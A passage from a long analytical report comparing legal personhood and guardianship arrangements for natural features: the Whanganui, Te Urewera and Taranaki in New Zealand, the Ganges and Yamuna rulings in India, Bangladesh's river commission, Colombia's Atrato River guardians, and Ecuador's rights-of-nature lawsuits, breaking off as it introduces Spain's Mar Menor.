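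The Te Urewera board manages the land, so it faces disputes that Te Pou Tupua mostly avoids. Opponents took the board to court over the demolition of huts in the forest. Huts shelter walkers and hunters, and reasonable people can disagree about whether a forest is better off with them. Te Urewera's legal personhood could not settle that question, but it meant that the challengers were opposing the body that speaks for the forest. Outside review of a guardian is therefore especially important when the guardian also manages the land.

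Parliament used the model again in 2025 for Taranaki Maunga, a volcano on the west coast of the North Island, and the peaks around it. The New Zealand Gazette's *Appointments to Te Tōpuni Kōkōrangi* (2025) names the four people the conservation minister chose to help represent the mountain until March 2028, and the Taranaki tribes choose the other four. Ministers select half of the mountain's representatives, as they do for the river, but only a third of Te Urewera's.

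## The Ganges and Yamuna and their short-lived court-appointed guardians

On March 20, 2017, the day New Zealand's Whanganui Act became law, two judges in the northern Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and its tributary the Yamuna to be legal persons and made three officials their guardians. The New Zealand settlement had taken years to negotiate, whereas the Indian judges created the guardians in two short paragraphs at the end of a case about mining and illegally occupied land. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling less than four months later. In 2019, judges in Bangladesh declared all of that country's rivers to be legal persons, with a national commission as guardian.

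### A case about mining and riverside land

Hindus worship both the Ganges and the Yamuna, and more than 500 million people depend on them for water, according to Natural Justice's *Ganges Case Summary* (2020). The rivers are also among the most polluted in the world. Mohammad Salim, a resident of the pilgrimage city of Haridwar, went to court over mining and stone crushing along the Ganges, according to Rediff's *SC stays U'khand HC order declaring Ganga, Yamuna as living* (2017).

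In December 2016 the Uttarakhand High Court banned mining in the Ganges riverbed and told officials to evict two occupiers of government land. It also ordered the central government to set up a board to manage the river, with members from Uttarakhand and neighbouring Uttar Pradesh. Three months later the occupiers were still there, and a central official told the judges that neither state was cooperating over the board. In *Mohd. Salim v. State of Uttarakhand* (2017), Justices Rajiv Sharma and Alok Singh called this "a sign of non-governance" and gave the district magistrate seven days to carry out the eviction or be treated as suspended.

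The judges then wrote that the two rivers were losing their very existence and that this called for extraordinary measures. They declared the rivers and all their tributaries and streams legal persons. Natural Justice notes that one objection in the later appeal was that nobody in the case had asked for legal personhood.

No one needed the rivers to be legal persons in order to sue over them. Salim had brought a public interest litigation, a type of case in which Indian judges let people sue on behalf of others without showing any injury of their own. India already had something close to open standing for environmental cases. Salim had won, but officials had not followed the court's orders. The judges may have hoped that named guardians would be easier to hold to account.

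### Idols, infants and New Zealand

The judges relied mainly on precedents about Hindu temples. Indian law has long treated a consecrated idol as a legal person that can own property. A manager called a *shebait* looks after the property and acts for the idol, much as a guardian acts for a child. In 1969 the Supreme Court held that an idol could be taxed through its shebait. In 1999 it recognised that some sacred images are products of nature that worshippers discover and do not have to consecrate, a description that suits a river well. In 2000 it reasoned that the law recognises such persons to serve the needs and faith of society. Jolly and Menon (2021) point out in *Of Ebbs and Flows* that the 2000 case concerned the Sikh holy book.

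The comparison is weaker on money, because worshippers give an idol land or funds for the shebait to manage, whereas the judges gave the Ganges no property. They did cite a 1972 decision that a deity could sue as a pauper, which would help a penniless river start a case but not pay damages if it lost one.

The Uttarakhand judges quoted an English judgment from the time of Edward I, which compared a church to an infant and said that infants should not be "disinherited by the negligence of their guardians". The passage is relevant to a weakness in Stone's proposal, under which a river loses its claim if its guardian loses the lawsuit. The judges did not say whether this principle would protect the Ganges from a careless guardian.

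Some of the wording in the March 20 ruling is very close to that of New Zealand's Whanganui Act, though the ruling never mentions New Zealand. It says the Indian rivers provide "physical and spiritual sustenance" and sustain communities "from mountains to sea", and it makes their guardians a "human face" who must promote their "health and well being". Dialogue Earth's *Indian regional court gives rights to nature* reports that a second ruling ten days later cited New Zealand's Te Urewera Act of 2014. The judges adopted the Whanganui Act's language but not its fund for the river, its joint appointments or its protection for guardians who act in good faith.

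Relying on Hindu belief also had drawbacks. Jolly and Menon argue that the judges paid too little attention to India's complicated religious politics and to the legal consequences of granting such vague rights. Faith may explain why people think a river deserves protection, but believers also put ashes and offerings into the water, and the ruling did not say whether this infringed the river's rights.

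### Officials in the place of parents

The judges invoked *parens patriae*, the power of a state or court to act as parent to those who cannot look after themselves. They placed three people *in loco parentis*, meaning in the position of a parent:

- the director of Namami Gange, the central government's programme for cleaning the Ganges
- the Chief Secretary of Uttarakhand, its most senior civil servant
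- the Advocate General of Uttarakhand, its chief lawyer, who was to represent the rivers in all legal proceedings

The ruling does not record that any of the guardians had agreed to serve. It ends with an order for court staff to send the Chief Secretary a copy. It sets no term of office, no procedure for replacing a guardian, and no reporting requirement.

The choice of guardians is also odd given the rest of the judgment. A few paragraphs earlier, the judges had criticised both states for failing the Ganges and ordered their chief secretaries to cooperate. They then appointed one of those chief secretaries as a guardian of the river. Stone had wanted guardians from outside government to avoid this problem.

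On March 30 the same judges extended personhood much further in the Uttarakhand High Court's *Lalit Miglani v. State of Uttarakhand* (2017), a case about pollution of the Ganges. The petitioner had asked them to extend it to the Himalayas, glaciers and streams. The judges noted that the Gangotri glacier, the source of the Ganges, had retreated more than 850 metres in 25 years. They declared the state's glaciers, rivers, lakes, air, meadows, forests, wetlands, springs and waterfalls legal persons, and anyone who harmed one of these would be treated as having harmed a human being. They also wrote that plucking a single leaf or blade of grass damages the environment everywhere, so the ruling, read literally, would treat mowing a meadow as harming a person.

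The March 30 ruling named seven guardians. Most were again officials, but the group also included the director of a judicial academy and M.C. Mehta, a lawyer known for his lawsuits over pollution of the Ganges. The judges said that people living beside rivers and lakes "must have their voice too", but they let the Chief Secretary decide whether to add public representatives, up to a maximum of seven.

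In the same case, a central official reported that the government had released 8.62 billion rupees for sewage treatment and restoring the Ganges. This money paid for government projects. The guardians did not control it and could not have used it to hire a lawyer or a scientist.

### The Ganges receives a legal notice

In April 2017 Swaroop Singh Pundir, a resident of Rishikesh, went to court to stop a rubbish dump on a ten-acre plot beside the Ganges. According to NDTV's *Ganga Receives 1st Legal Notice After Getting Human Status* (2017), the High Court sent the river a legal notice asking why its land had been given for the dump. The state government, the town council and two pollution control boards also received notices, according to Scroll.in's *Uttarakhand HC issues legal notice to river Ganga*.

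Bringing the river into the case about the dump could have been useful, because its representative could have told the judges what the dump would do to the water. But under the March 20 ruling that representative was the Advocate General, who ordinarily represents the state. If the state wanted to defend the dump and the river's interest was to stop it, the same lawyer would have had to argue both sides or abandon one client.

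### Who pays for a flood?

Uttarakhand's government appealed to the Supreme Court, focusing on what the rivers' new status would mean in practice. One of its ministers insisted that the state did not oppose the status itself, according to The Independent (Bangladesh)'s *Ganga, Jamuna not living entities* (2017).

Uttarakhand's government complained that the High Court had ignored that both rivers flow through other states, the legal news site Bar and Bench reported. This was a serious defect because the ruling covered the Ganges and all its tributaries, but two of the three guardians had authority only in Uttarakhand. If a tannery downstream in Uttar Pradesh poisoned the water, Uttarakhand's Chief Secretary could not have inspected or closed it. The March 30 ruling avoided this problem by appointing guardians only for natural entities within Uttarakhand. But it described the rivers as an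 indivisible whole from the glaciers to the ocean, which is hard to reconcile with a guardianship that stops at a state border.

The other complaint was about money, because the High Court had given the rivers the "duties and liabilities of a living person" as well as the rights. In its appeal, the state asked whether flood victims could now sue the Chief Secretary for damages, and whether the state would have to pay, according to HuffPost India (2017). OsloMet's *The Ganges and Yamuna Rivers* also lists the families of people who drown as possible claimants. The worry was plausible in Uttarakhand, where floods and landslides had killed more than 5,000 people in June 2013.

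Officials' fear of having to pay with their own money was probably exaggerated. According to a legal textbook quoted in the March 20 ruling, an agent who acts for an idol binds the idol without being personally bound. The same should hold for a river. A family would also have to show that the river was legally at fault, and it is hard to see how a river could be negligent. But the judges did not settle either point, so a civil servant who had not volunteered for the job had good reason to want an answer before the next monsoon.

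Protecting the guardians would not give the river money to pay damages. If a family won damages against the Ganges, it would turn to the state for payment, and the state might then become the insurer of everyone living on the flood plain. If the state refused to pay, the judgment would be worthless. A legislature can deal with this by giving the river a fund, limiting what it can owe and specifying who pays the rest. Judges cannot easily do all of that when deciding a lawsuit about something else.

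### The stay and what followed

On July 7, 2017, Chief Justice J.S. Khehar and Justice D.Y. Chandrachud stayed the March 20 ruling, suspending it until the appeal was decided. Media Vigil's *Misreporting on rivers juristic, legal persons and living entities* (2017) says that journalists misreported the one-sentence order. The Supreme Court gave no opinion on whether a river can be a legal person, so OsloMet is wrong to say that the Court overturned the ruling.

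The central government appealed separately against the March 30 ruling. Jolly and Menon found both appeals grouped together on the Supreme Court's list for December 2019 and conclude that this effectively suspended the second ruling as well. The court seems not to have issued a final decision, so the rivers' personhood remains unresolved. Their guardians have had no duties under the March 20 ruling since the stay.

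The stay has not stopped other Indian judges from using the idea. In July 2026 the Madras High Court, in the south, recognised the Tamirabarani River as a legal person, according to LiveLaw's *Madras High Court Recognizes Tamirabarani River As Juristic Person* (2026). The court ruled that people may not pollute the river in the name of religion but allowed them to immerse ashes, which begins to answer a question the Uttarakhand judges had left open.

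The guardians held office for 109 days, too short a time to have any measurable effect on the water. The problem that had started Salim's case continued downstream. Shrivastava (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Directs Bihar Govt To Clear Encroachments Along Banks Of Ganga* that in July 2026 the Supreme Court gave the state of Bihar six weeks to remove all unauthorised buildings from a stretch of riverbank in Patna. In October the Court gave Bihar another 12 weeks, as Chacko (2026) records in *Daily Court Digest*. The judges didn't need to treat the Ganges as a person to give these orders, but they had the same trouble as the Uttarakhand judges in getting a state government to act on time.

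### Bangladesh's river commission

The Turag River runs past Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh, where builders had filled in parts of it and factories had polluted the rest. The group Human Rights and Peace for Bangladesh brought a public interest case in 2016. In early 2019 the High Court Division of Bangladesh's Supreme Court declared the Turag a legal person, extended the same status to every river in the country, and placed the rivers in the care of the National River Conservation Commission. The court also relied on the public trust doctrine, as California's judges had in the Mono Lake case.

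This choice avoided some of the mistakes made in Uttarakhand. A 2013 statute had set up the commission to protect rivers, so its members had accepted that kind of work when they took the job. It also had staff, a public budget and responsibility for the whole country, so a river did not change guardians at a district boundary. But it could do little about water held back in India, where the Farakka Barrage diverts part of the Ganges just before the river enters Bangladesh.

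The commission's main weakness was that it could not fine a polluter or order anyone to demolish a building. The 2013 statute only allowed it to investigate a river's condition and recommend action. The judges knew this and told the government to strengthen the law. On appeal in 2020, the country's highest court largely upheld the ruling but reduced some of its orders to recommendations.

The commission did make good use of publicity. With the help of district officials, it compiled lists of more than 50,000 people and companies that had illegally occupied rivers and their banks, and it reported that officials had removed about a third of them. Journalists and campaigners could use the lists to hold officials to account, but the evictions depended on local administrators and the inland water transport authority. In 2019 the authority's crews demolished thousands of structures along the rivers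 around Dhaka. Some were the homes of poor families, who were far less able to resist than factory owners.

The commission also depended on the government for its leadership. In October 2023 the government removed the commission's chairman, Manjur Ahmed Chowdhury, weeks after he had publicly linked a minister to illegal sand mining in the Meghna River. By then a proposed law to give the commission enforcement powers had been in draft for about three years. The guardians in Uttarakhand had considerable power as officials but had not asked for the role. Chowdhury was willing to speak for a river against a minister, but the government could dismiss him on its own, which New Zealand's ministers cannot do to the people who speak for the Whanganui.

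## The Atrato River and its community guardians

Colombia's Constitutional Court recognised the Atrato River as a holder of rights on November 10, 2016, four months before the Uttarakhand judges declared the Ganges a legal person. It told the government and the communities along the river to choose one guardian each. The government's guardian is the environment ministry, and the communities chose fourteen people to share the role. Ten years later, the guardians have a recognised role in official planning for the river, but the illegal gold mining that the court wanted to end has spread.

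### Dredges and mercury

The Atrato runs about 750 kilometres from the western Andes to the Caribbean, mostly through the rainforests of Chocó, one of Colombia's poorest departments. According to the Corte Constitucional's ruling, *Sentencia T-622/16* (2016), about 87 per cent of Chocó's 500,000 people are Afro-Colombian and 10 per cent are indigenous. Their communities hold 96 per cent of the land collectively. For centuries they lived by farming, fishing, hunting and small-scale gold mining.

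Miners with heavy machinery arrived in the late 1990s. They suck gravel from the riverbed with dredges, which local people call "dragons", and dig open pits beside the water with excavators. They then add mercury, which binds to the gold, and heat the mixture until the mercury evaporates. Some of the mercury ends up in the river and some in the air. People along the Atrato drink its water and eat its fish. In 2013 Codechocó, the regional environmental agency, estimated that about 200 illegal mining sites and 54 dredges were operating.

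Community organisations filed a *tutela*, a fast legal action for protecting fundamental rights. Tierra Digna, a Colombian legal centre, represented them. The primer *El río Atrato hoy ¡tiene derechos!* counts 26 state bodies among the defendants. Two courts rejected the claim in 2015 before the Constitutional Court took it up.

The judges asked officials about the contamination and found that they knew very little. The National Institute of Health knew of no research into deaths linked to the river's pollution, or into mercury's effects on plants and animals. Corpourabá, the agency for the part of the basin in neighbouring Antioquia, had tested 18 swamps connected to the river and by 2006 had found no concentrations above the permitted limits. The court applied the precautionary principle, under which officials should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious harm. It also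 ordered a proper study.

### Biocultural rights

The ruling relies on what the court called biocultural rights, the rights of ethnic communities to manage and look after their lands and natural resources under their own laws and customs. The court reasoned that the communities' culture and the nature around them depend on each other, so the law should protect both together.

Strictly speaking, biocultural rights belong to people. In a separate order, the court recognised the river's own rights to protection, conservation, maintenance and restoration. That order may have mattered less for the clean-up than it appears, because the judges had already found that the state had violated the communities' rights to life, health, water, food and territory by failing to act against the mining. That finding alone would probably have justified every order about pollution. Recognising the river's rights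 did, however, give it a legal representative.

Stone imagined guardians who would defend a river against its users, whereas the Colombian judges expected the users themselves to defend it, because they suffer when it is polluted. This gives the guardians a strong reason to do the job well, but gold mining puts them in a difficult position. Small-scale mining is one of the traditions that the court told officials to respect, and it acknowledged in a footnote that some local people depend on the illegal mines for their income. The government was supposed to help them find other work. Until it does, a guardian who calls for the army to destroy a dredge may be putting a neighbour out of work.

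### What the court ordered

The main orders, with deadlines that run from the date the court notified the parties, were as follows.

| Order | What must happen | Who is responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Choose the river's guardians and form a commission with advisers | The President and the communities | One month for the guardians, three for the commission |
| 5 | Start a plan to clean up the river, restore its channel and replant damaged land | The environment, finance and defence ministries, two regional agencies, two governors' offices and the municipalities | One year |
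| 6 | Carry out a plan to end illegal mining throughout Chocó | The defence ministry, police, army, prosecutors, two governors' offices and the municipalities | Six months |
| 7 | Carry out a plan to restore food supplies and traditional livelihoods | The agriculture, interior and finance ministries, two national departments, two governors' offices and the municipalities | Six months |
| 8 | Study mercury in the river and its people, and create indicators of the river's condition | The environment and health ministries, the National Institute of Health and two regional agencies | Start within three months, finish the study within nine |
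| 9 | Monitor all of this and convene a panel of experts | The inspector general, the ombudsman and the state auditor | Panel within three months, reports every six |
| 11 | Provide enough money each year | The President, the finance ministry and the planning department | Every year |

The Atrato ruling is far more detailed than the one in Uttarakhand, which named guardians but specified little else. It also divides the work so widely that no single official is clearly to blame if the river stays polluted. Some of the deadlines seem unrealistic. The police and army had six months to carry out a plan to eliminate an industry that had operated for almost twenty years, often under the protection of armed groups.

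Most of these orders depend on one another. Officials need the mercury study to know where to clean, and cleaning a stretch of river achieves little if dredges are still working upstream. Failure on order 6 was therefore likely to undermine orders 5 and 7.

### Fourteen people and a ministry

The court had asked the communities for one representative. The Rafto Foundation's *The Collegiate Body of Guardians of the Atrato River* (2026) explains that the communities decided one person could not speak for everyone along the river. Instead, seven local organisations each chose a man and a woman, and the fourteen guardians make decisions together. Rafto, a Norwegian human rights foundation, awarded them its annual prize in 2026.

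The government and the communities each choose their own guardians for the Atrato, whereas New Zealand's two-member office is appointed jointly. The court gave the government no power to replace the guardians the communities choose, so a minister could not easily remove them the way Bangladesh's government removed the chairman of its river commission. But the order sets no term of office and no procedure for removing a guardian who neglects the work, leaving both to the seven organisations. It also provides no way to settle disagreements between the community guardians and the ministry, which are quite likely.

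The ministry is an awkward guardian because it was one of the bodies the court found responsible for the crisis. The Ministerio de Ambiente's progress report *Noveno Informe de avance de cumplimiento de la sentencia T 622* (2022) acknowledges its "double role" as the river's legal representative and as a body under orders itself. If the ministry falls behind on the clean-up, it breaks the court's order while representing the river. The community guardians can object, but they would be complaining about their fellow representative.

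The guardians can represent the river in legal matters, and officials must work out the clean-up and livelihood plans in agreement with the communities. The court required the guardians to invite the Humboldt Institute, a Colombian research body on biodiversity, and the conservation group WWF Colombia to join the team that advises them. The community guardians, who are also advised by lawyers from the non-profit centre Siembra, spend much of their time recording where miners are at work, teaching people about the damage and pressing officials to act. They cannot seize a dredge, cancel a mining permit or give orders to the police, because the court left those powers with the authorities that already held them.

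The court's order does not give the guardians a salary or a budget that they control. Order 11 requires the government to fund the ruling as a whole but reserves none of the money for them. Rafto describes their resources as minimal. They have a legal right to take part in planning, but testing water samples and travelling along a river with few roads both cost money. If a ministry pays for the meetings, it can also decide how many to hold.

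The work is dangerous too. Armed groups and criminal networks dominate much of the basin, where they mine gold and move weapons and drugs. For *Desplazados por las dragas en Colombia* (2026), Mongabay Latam reporters travelled to Quibdó, Chocó's capital, in October 2026 to meet the guardians and their lawyers. They withheld the names and locations of everyone who agreed to talk. A person who had fled illegal mining asked them what use there was in reporting it while an armed man watched from behind. Stone worried that guardians might be lazy or have conflicts of interest, but he was not writing about places where they could be killed for doing the job properly.

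### Checking on compliance

Three state watchdogs monitor compliance with the ruling, led by the inspector general, who investigates misconduct by officials. They report every six months to the Constitutional Court and to an administrative tribunal in Bogotá. The monitoring committee spent part of its early effort organising itself and the expert panel (Comité de Seguimiento, *Segundo Informe*, 2018). In December 2020 the tribunal reviewed the environment ministry's record as the river's representative (Tribunal Administrativo de Cundinamarca, *Auto de verificación de cumplimiento No. 004*, 2020). The expert panel gave a joint opinion on the ministry's seventh progress report in April 2021, more than three months after the committee had requested the opinion (Panel de Expertos, 2021).

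This is closer supervision than almost any other river's guardians receive. It has produced many reports, and the ministry was still publishing them for the period up to December 2025. However, much of their information comes from the bodies under supervision, and the state auditor has found some of it too unreliable to show what is happening to the river.

### The record, order by order

The environment ministry designated the commission of guardians on May 22, 2018, a year and a half after the ruling and long past the government's first deadline. *Avances de las Órdenes Judiciales por la Corporación Autónoma Regional del Chocó* (Moreno Mena, Rojas Lemus and Hinestroza Cuesta, 2026) examined what Codechocó had done to comply. The agency said the late appointment had delayed everything else, since it had to agree each measure with the communities through the guardians. That may be true, but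 the ministry was responsible for the delay in issuing the resolution.

Codechocó lacked the technical capacity to carry out the mercury study, and the health ministry took over. Moreno Mena and colleagues report preparatory meetings but no results, years after the nine-month deadline had passed. The agencies responsible for the clean-up therefore had to plan it without knowing which communities had absorbed the most mercury.

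As part of the clean-up, Codechocó drew up six projects to restore land that miners had damaged. By its own account, two were under way, two had official approval but no money, and two were still under review. One project on the Quito River, a tributary that miners have damaged especially badly, covers 170 hectares, involves planting more than 217,000 trees and is benefiting about 100 families.

The agency carried out eight operations against illegal mining along the Quito River, and the army reported destroying eight mining sites. The same efforts identified 21 large dredges, two smaller ones and six excavators on a single stretch of the river. Codechocó has no troops, and much of its work consisted of writing letters. Its list of actions includes a letter asking the police commander to act against illegal mining, a second repeating the request, and two similar letters to the governor.

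Order 7 was meant to prevent illegal mining from driving people off their land. Mongabay Latam found that families who used to live by farming and panning for gold were still leaving. Official statistics don't record displacement by mining separately, and it is hard to distinguish from displacement by the armed conflict, so nobody knows how many have gone.

The Contraloría General de la República's *Acuse de aceptación de rendición* (2026), a receipt for a plan that the environment ministry filed in July 2026, sets out the state auditor's findings and the ministry's promised remedies. The ministry had built a dashboard of indicators for the river's condition, as order 8 required, but it had no regular procedure for collecting or validating the data, so readers could not rely on the dashboard to tell whether the river was getting better or worse. The dashboard also could not produce health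 warnings. For the land restoration projects, officials had no maps or coordinates marking the areas they had worked on, which made it difficult to check how many hectares had recovered.

The auditor also found weak compliance with order 5 as a whole, poor coordination between government bodies, and no solution to the river's underlying problems. The ministry promised better data procedures by October 2026 and an improved dashboard by March 2027. For the broader finding about underlying problems, the only remedy it listed was guidelines for handling and disposing of seized mercury. These are useful, but they apply only after officials have found the miners and confiscated their mercury.

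### Why 87 per cent and 17 per cent can both be right

In its report on its 2020–2023 plan, Codechocó said it had complied with up to 87 per cent of order 5. Moreno Mena and colleagues put Codechocó's progress on the clean-up activities at 17 per cent. Both figures could be correct, because they measure different things.

The 87 per cent mainly measures planning. Codechocó counted how many of the clean-up order's themes its own plan covered. Codechocó lists 15 themes and 58 projects. If 15 is the full number of themes, covering 13 would give 87 per cent. An agency can reach that figure on the day it adopts its plan, before it has planted any trees or removed any mercury. The 17 per cent is the share of the required activities that the agency had carried out.

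The lower figure is the better guide to what happened on the river, but the period it covers is unclear. The article's abstract gives the period as 2016 to 2025, while its discussion and conclusions give 2016 to 2021. If the figure ends in 2021, it is five years old and the agency may have done more since. It also appears to come from Codechocó's own management reports. It still measures activities, so an agency could complete all of them and leave the fish as contaminated as before.

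A guardian who hears "87 per cent" at a meeting in Bogotá needs to ask what it is a percentage of. The missing maps and unchecked indicators do the most harm here, because independent measurements of the river would settle the argument.

### Mining and mercury since the ruling

Illegal mining has grown since the court ordered the government to eradicate it. Mongabay Latam's analysis found that mining on Colombia's indigenous and Afro-Colombian lands increased by 83 per cent over ten years, faster than in the country as a whole. Nearly three-quarters of that mining, by area, is in Chocó.

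These figures show that mining on ethnic lands in Chocó also grew. For every 100 hectares of mining on ethnic lands across Colombia at the start of the decade, there were 183 at the end, about 135 of them in Chocó. Even if all of the original 100 hectares had been in Chocó, the area mined there would have grown by about a third, and the real increase was probably larger.

Mongabay Latam also reports that 88 per cent of the river-gravel gold mining detected in Chocó in 2025 was illicit or unauthorised. This is the share of mining that lacked permission, not the total amount, and some of the miners may have been poor people without permits rather than armed groups. Chocó also includes rivers outside the Atrato basin, such as the San Juan, but the court's order covered the whole department, so it is fair to judge the order by department-wide figures.

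There is also little sign of improvement in the evidence on mercury. *The Atrato River Was Given Rights*, Meira's assessment for the Earth Law Center, describes two studies led by L. Córdoba-Tovar. The 2023 study found mercury in the sediment at levels that posed a moderate to high ecological risk, especially near illegal mines, and the 2025 study documented mercury building up in fish throughout the basin. UN human rights experts also raised the pollution in a 2025 letter to Colombia. Rafto cites the letter as evidence that mercury has accumulated in the soil, water and aquatic life.

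It is harder to say whether contamination has worsened since 2016, because there was no good baseline. Meira writes that the court cited studies finding 60 parts per million of mercury in water that local people used. That is about 10,000 times the World Health Organization's guideline for drinking water, so high that the figure may refer to something else, such as hair samples. People's exposure is the most important measure but also the least certain. Mercury can damage the nervous system, particularly in young children, and families that depend on the river for food cannot simply stop eating fish while officials complete their studies.

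Even if the mining stopped tomorrow, mercury would remain in the sediment and could keep moving into fish, so a slow recovery would not by itself prove that the guardians had failed. The growth in mining is stronger evidence that the ruling has been ineffective, because the government could in principle have stopped it.

### What the ruling changed

The ruling gave the communities better access to the state. Before 2016 they had to sue to get ministries to discuss the river with them. Now they have a formal commission, a right to help write the plans, and a monitoring system they can complain to. Communication with the national government has improved. They can also attract attention abroad, as the Rafto Prize shows, and that attention may offer some protection against threats.

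This influence has been greatest in preparing plans. Local communities still have much less say in environmental agencies' ordinary decisions, and seven years after the ruling most of the work was still preparatory. The court told people that the government had violated their rights and would now fix the problem, but many of them can still see dredges from the riverbank. Their disappointment could be damaging in a region where people already had little reason to trust the state.

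### Why the mining continues

Armed groups are the most convincing explanation for the lack of progress on the river itself. Moreno Mena and colleagues report that Codechocó's staff could not safely reach the most polluted places because armed groups were there and the police and army were not. The groups also profit from many of the mines, so they have a reason to keep inspectors out. Mongabay Latam's sources add that illegal miners buy the silence of some communities, while people in others leave without reporting anything.

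Higher gold prices have made the problem worse. An ounce of gold cost about $1,250 when the court ruled and passed $4,000 in October 2025, so miners can now recover the cost of replacing a dredge that the army destroys much sooner. But price alone does not explain why mining grew faster on ethnic lands than in the country as a whole, because miners receive much the same price everywhere in Colombia. Those lands may have more gold in their rivers. They are also remote, and the state is often absent.

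Lack of money has slowed much of the clean-up. Codechocó does not have enough money of its own and spent much of its time writing funding proposals. Even approved projects had to wait. More money would pay for more trees and better laboratories, but it would do less about the mining, because a larger environmental agency still could not enter an area that an armed group controls.

Sanctions are weak partly because responsibility is divided among several agencies. Under the decree that governs tutelas, a judge can fine an official who disobeys a ruling or jail them for up to six months. That works best when one official has refused to do one specific thing. In the Atrato case, Codechocó can say it was waiting for the health ministry, and the environment ministry can blame the police. It is also hard to justify jailing an official who tried and failed to remove an armed group.

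The court's orders bind the state, but the people who put the mercury in the river are not parties to the case. Stone designed his guardian to sue a factory with an owner, an address and money to pay damages, but the owners of an illegal dredge can hide their identity and move it upstream. The guardians can only press the state to find them, so their success depends on how much control the state has over Chocó. The same guardians might achieve much more on a river whose main polluter was a licensed tannery.

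### The government elected in 2026

Abelardo de la Espriella narrowly won Colombia's presidential election in June 2026. Meira reports that he had promised to expand oil and gas production, shrink the government and take a harder line on security. His government inherited the ministry's plan for answering the auditor, and the previous minister had left most of that plan for it to carry out.

A tougher security policy could help the Atrato if the government removed the armed groups from the mines and kept enough police there to prevent their return. Sending soldiers to destroy a few dredges and leave would achieve little, especially if cuts to the environmental agencies left nobody to restore the land.

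According to Díaz Páez (2026), in *Consulta previa y cambio climático*, the new government is also moving to change prior consultation, the process that requires officials to consult ethnic communities before approving projects or measures that affect them. Díaz Páez writes about a different court order, on climate change, but the consultation rules also matter on the Atrato. Order 5 guarantees the communities' participation in the clean-up under an international convention on indigenous and tribal peoples, which is also the basis of prior consultation in Colombia. Weaker rules would not cancel that order, but they could make it easier to approve new mines or roads in the basin over the communities' objections.

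Under the court's ruling, the President also chooses the state's guardian for the river. The court suggested the environment ministry, but de la Espriella could apparently appoint a different institution, including one with less interest in the environment. The fourteen community guardians would remain.

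## Ecuador and the Mar Menor, where anyone may sue for nature

Open standing lets anyone sue without showing a personal injury. Ecuador's 2008 constitution lets anyone sue to protect nature anywhere in the country, and appoints no guardians. In 2022 Spain's parliament gave everyone the same right for one polluted lagoon, the Mar Menor, and created three bodies to look after it. Both systems let people with no connection to a protected place defend it in court, even if nobody visits it, which American law does not allow. But the people who sue may want different things for the same place, and some may argue its case badly.

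### The rule in Ecuador's constitution

Article 71 of Ecuador's constitution gives nature, or Pacha Mama, the right to exist and to maintain and regenerate its life cycles. Any person, community, people or nation can call on the authorities to enforce this right. *Representing Rights of Nature*, by May, Bruce and colleagues, explains that plaintiffs do so through a protection action, a fast procedure for constitutional rights much like Colombia's tutela. They can make the claim orally and without a lawyer. If a public body fails to answer the plaintiff's factual claims, the judge presumes they are true. Article 72 adds a right to restoration, separate from any compensation owed to people.

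Ecuador's approach comes close to meeting Stone's three tests for holding a right. Anyone can sue on nature's behalf, the judge considers the injury to nature, and the remedy goes to the damaged place. Ecuador left out the permanent guardian who would watch over the place between cases.

Judges have also applied nature's rights when neither side mentioned them. In an example from May and colleagues, the president proposed to stop treating certain shrimp-farming areas as public property, on the ground that the sea no longer influenced them. The Constitutional Court rejected the proposal, citing both the people who depended on the coast for work and nature's right to exist and regenerate.

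### The Vilcabamba River

The provincial government of Loja, in southern Ecuador, widened a road beside the Vilcabamba River without an environmental permit. Its crews dumped rock and soil in the water, and floods in 2009 damaged land along the banks. Richard Wheeler and Eleanor Huddle, two foreigners who owned some of that land, sued to enforce the river's rights, though they could have claimed for their own losses.

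The first judge rejected the case. On March 30, 2011, Loja's provincial court ruled for the river, and this is usually considered the first successful lawsuit of its kind. The court required the provincial government to prove that the roadworks were harmless, but it could not. The judges let the road go ahead but ordered the province to obtain the permits, clean up the rubble and spilled fuel, and apologise in a newspaper.

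The province published the apology and started some of the other work. The judges had told the environment ministry's regional director and the ombudsman's office in Loja to monitor compliance. The plaintiffs still considered the clean-up incomplete and complained to the Constitutional Court in 2012. They had a reason to persist because they owned land on the river, whereas a plaintiff without land there might have stopped after winning.

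### The Los Cedros forest

Los Cedros is a cloud forest reserve in northern Ecuador and home to the brown-headed spider monkey, one of the world's rarest primates. The government had granted the state mining company concessions over about two-thirds of the reserve, and the company brought in a Canadian partner to explore for metals. The municipality of Cotacachi, where the forest lies, went to court to stop the project.

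The Constitutional Court ruled for the forest on November 10, 2021. The companies had only begun to explore, so there was little damage to prove. Because mining might drive species to extinction or destroy the ecosystem, the court relied on the precautionary principle, as Colombia's judges had for the Atrato. It cancelled the project's environmental and water permits, banned mining throughout the reserve, and told officials to write a management plan with local people.

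The companies stopped work and withdrew, but officials have been slower with the plan. Both cases suggest that governments find it easier to comply with an order to stop than with an order to repair. Stopping the mine cost the state some future revenue but required no budget. The defendants were a public company and its partner, whose managers were easy to find and could not ignore the country's highest court, whereas the miners on the Atrato are much harder to reach.

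### Who sues, and how often they win

Figures on these lawsuits are scarce. The political scientists Craig Kauffman and Pamela Martin examined 13 early cases and found that most had succeeded, though judges were less willing to obstruct projects that mattered to the national government. In 2013, for example, a judge refused to halt the Mirador copper mine in the Amazon, reasoning that the campaigners were pursuing a private goal while the mine served the public interest. The Sierra Club's lawyers had feared similar reasoning in the Mineral King case.

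A success rate from so few cases is weak evidence of how well the system protects nature. Plaintiffs choose cases they think they can win, and a ruling like the one on the Vilcabamba counts as a success regardless of how much rubble remains in the river.

The state has been one of the plaintiffs. In 2011 the interior ministry asked a judge to protect rivers in the province of Esmeraldas from illegal gold mining, and soldiers then destroyed dozens of excavators. In another case, a shrimp farmer won a court order protecting his business inside a mangrove reserve. The environment ministry challenged the order, and the Constitutional Court overturned it in 2015 because the lower judges had ignored nature's rights. But in the Los Cedros case, the same ministry defended the permit it had given the miners.

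In July 2025 President Daniel Noboa merged the environment ministry into the ministry responsible for energy and mining, so the officials best placed to enforce nature's rights now work for a ministry that promotes mining. That November, voters rejected his proposal for an assembly to write a new constitution, which could have removed or weakened those rights. Open standing is useful here because a town or a resident can sue without the ministry's help.

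### A lagoon with 639,826 signatures

The Mar Menor, a lagoon on Spain's south-eastern coast, covers 135 square kilometres and averages only four metres deep. A long sandbar separates it from the Mediterranean. Nitrates and phosphates, mainly from intensive farming, feed its algae. In 2016 the algae turned the lagoon into what people called "green soup", and in 2019 thousands of suffocated fish washed up on its shores. More than 55,000 people then marched in Cartagena to demand action.

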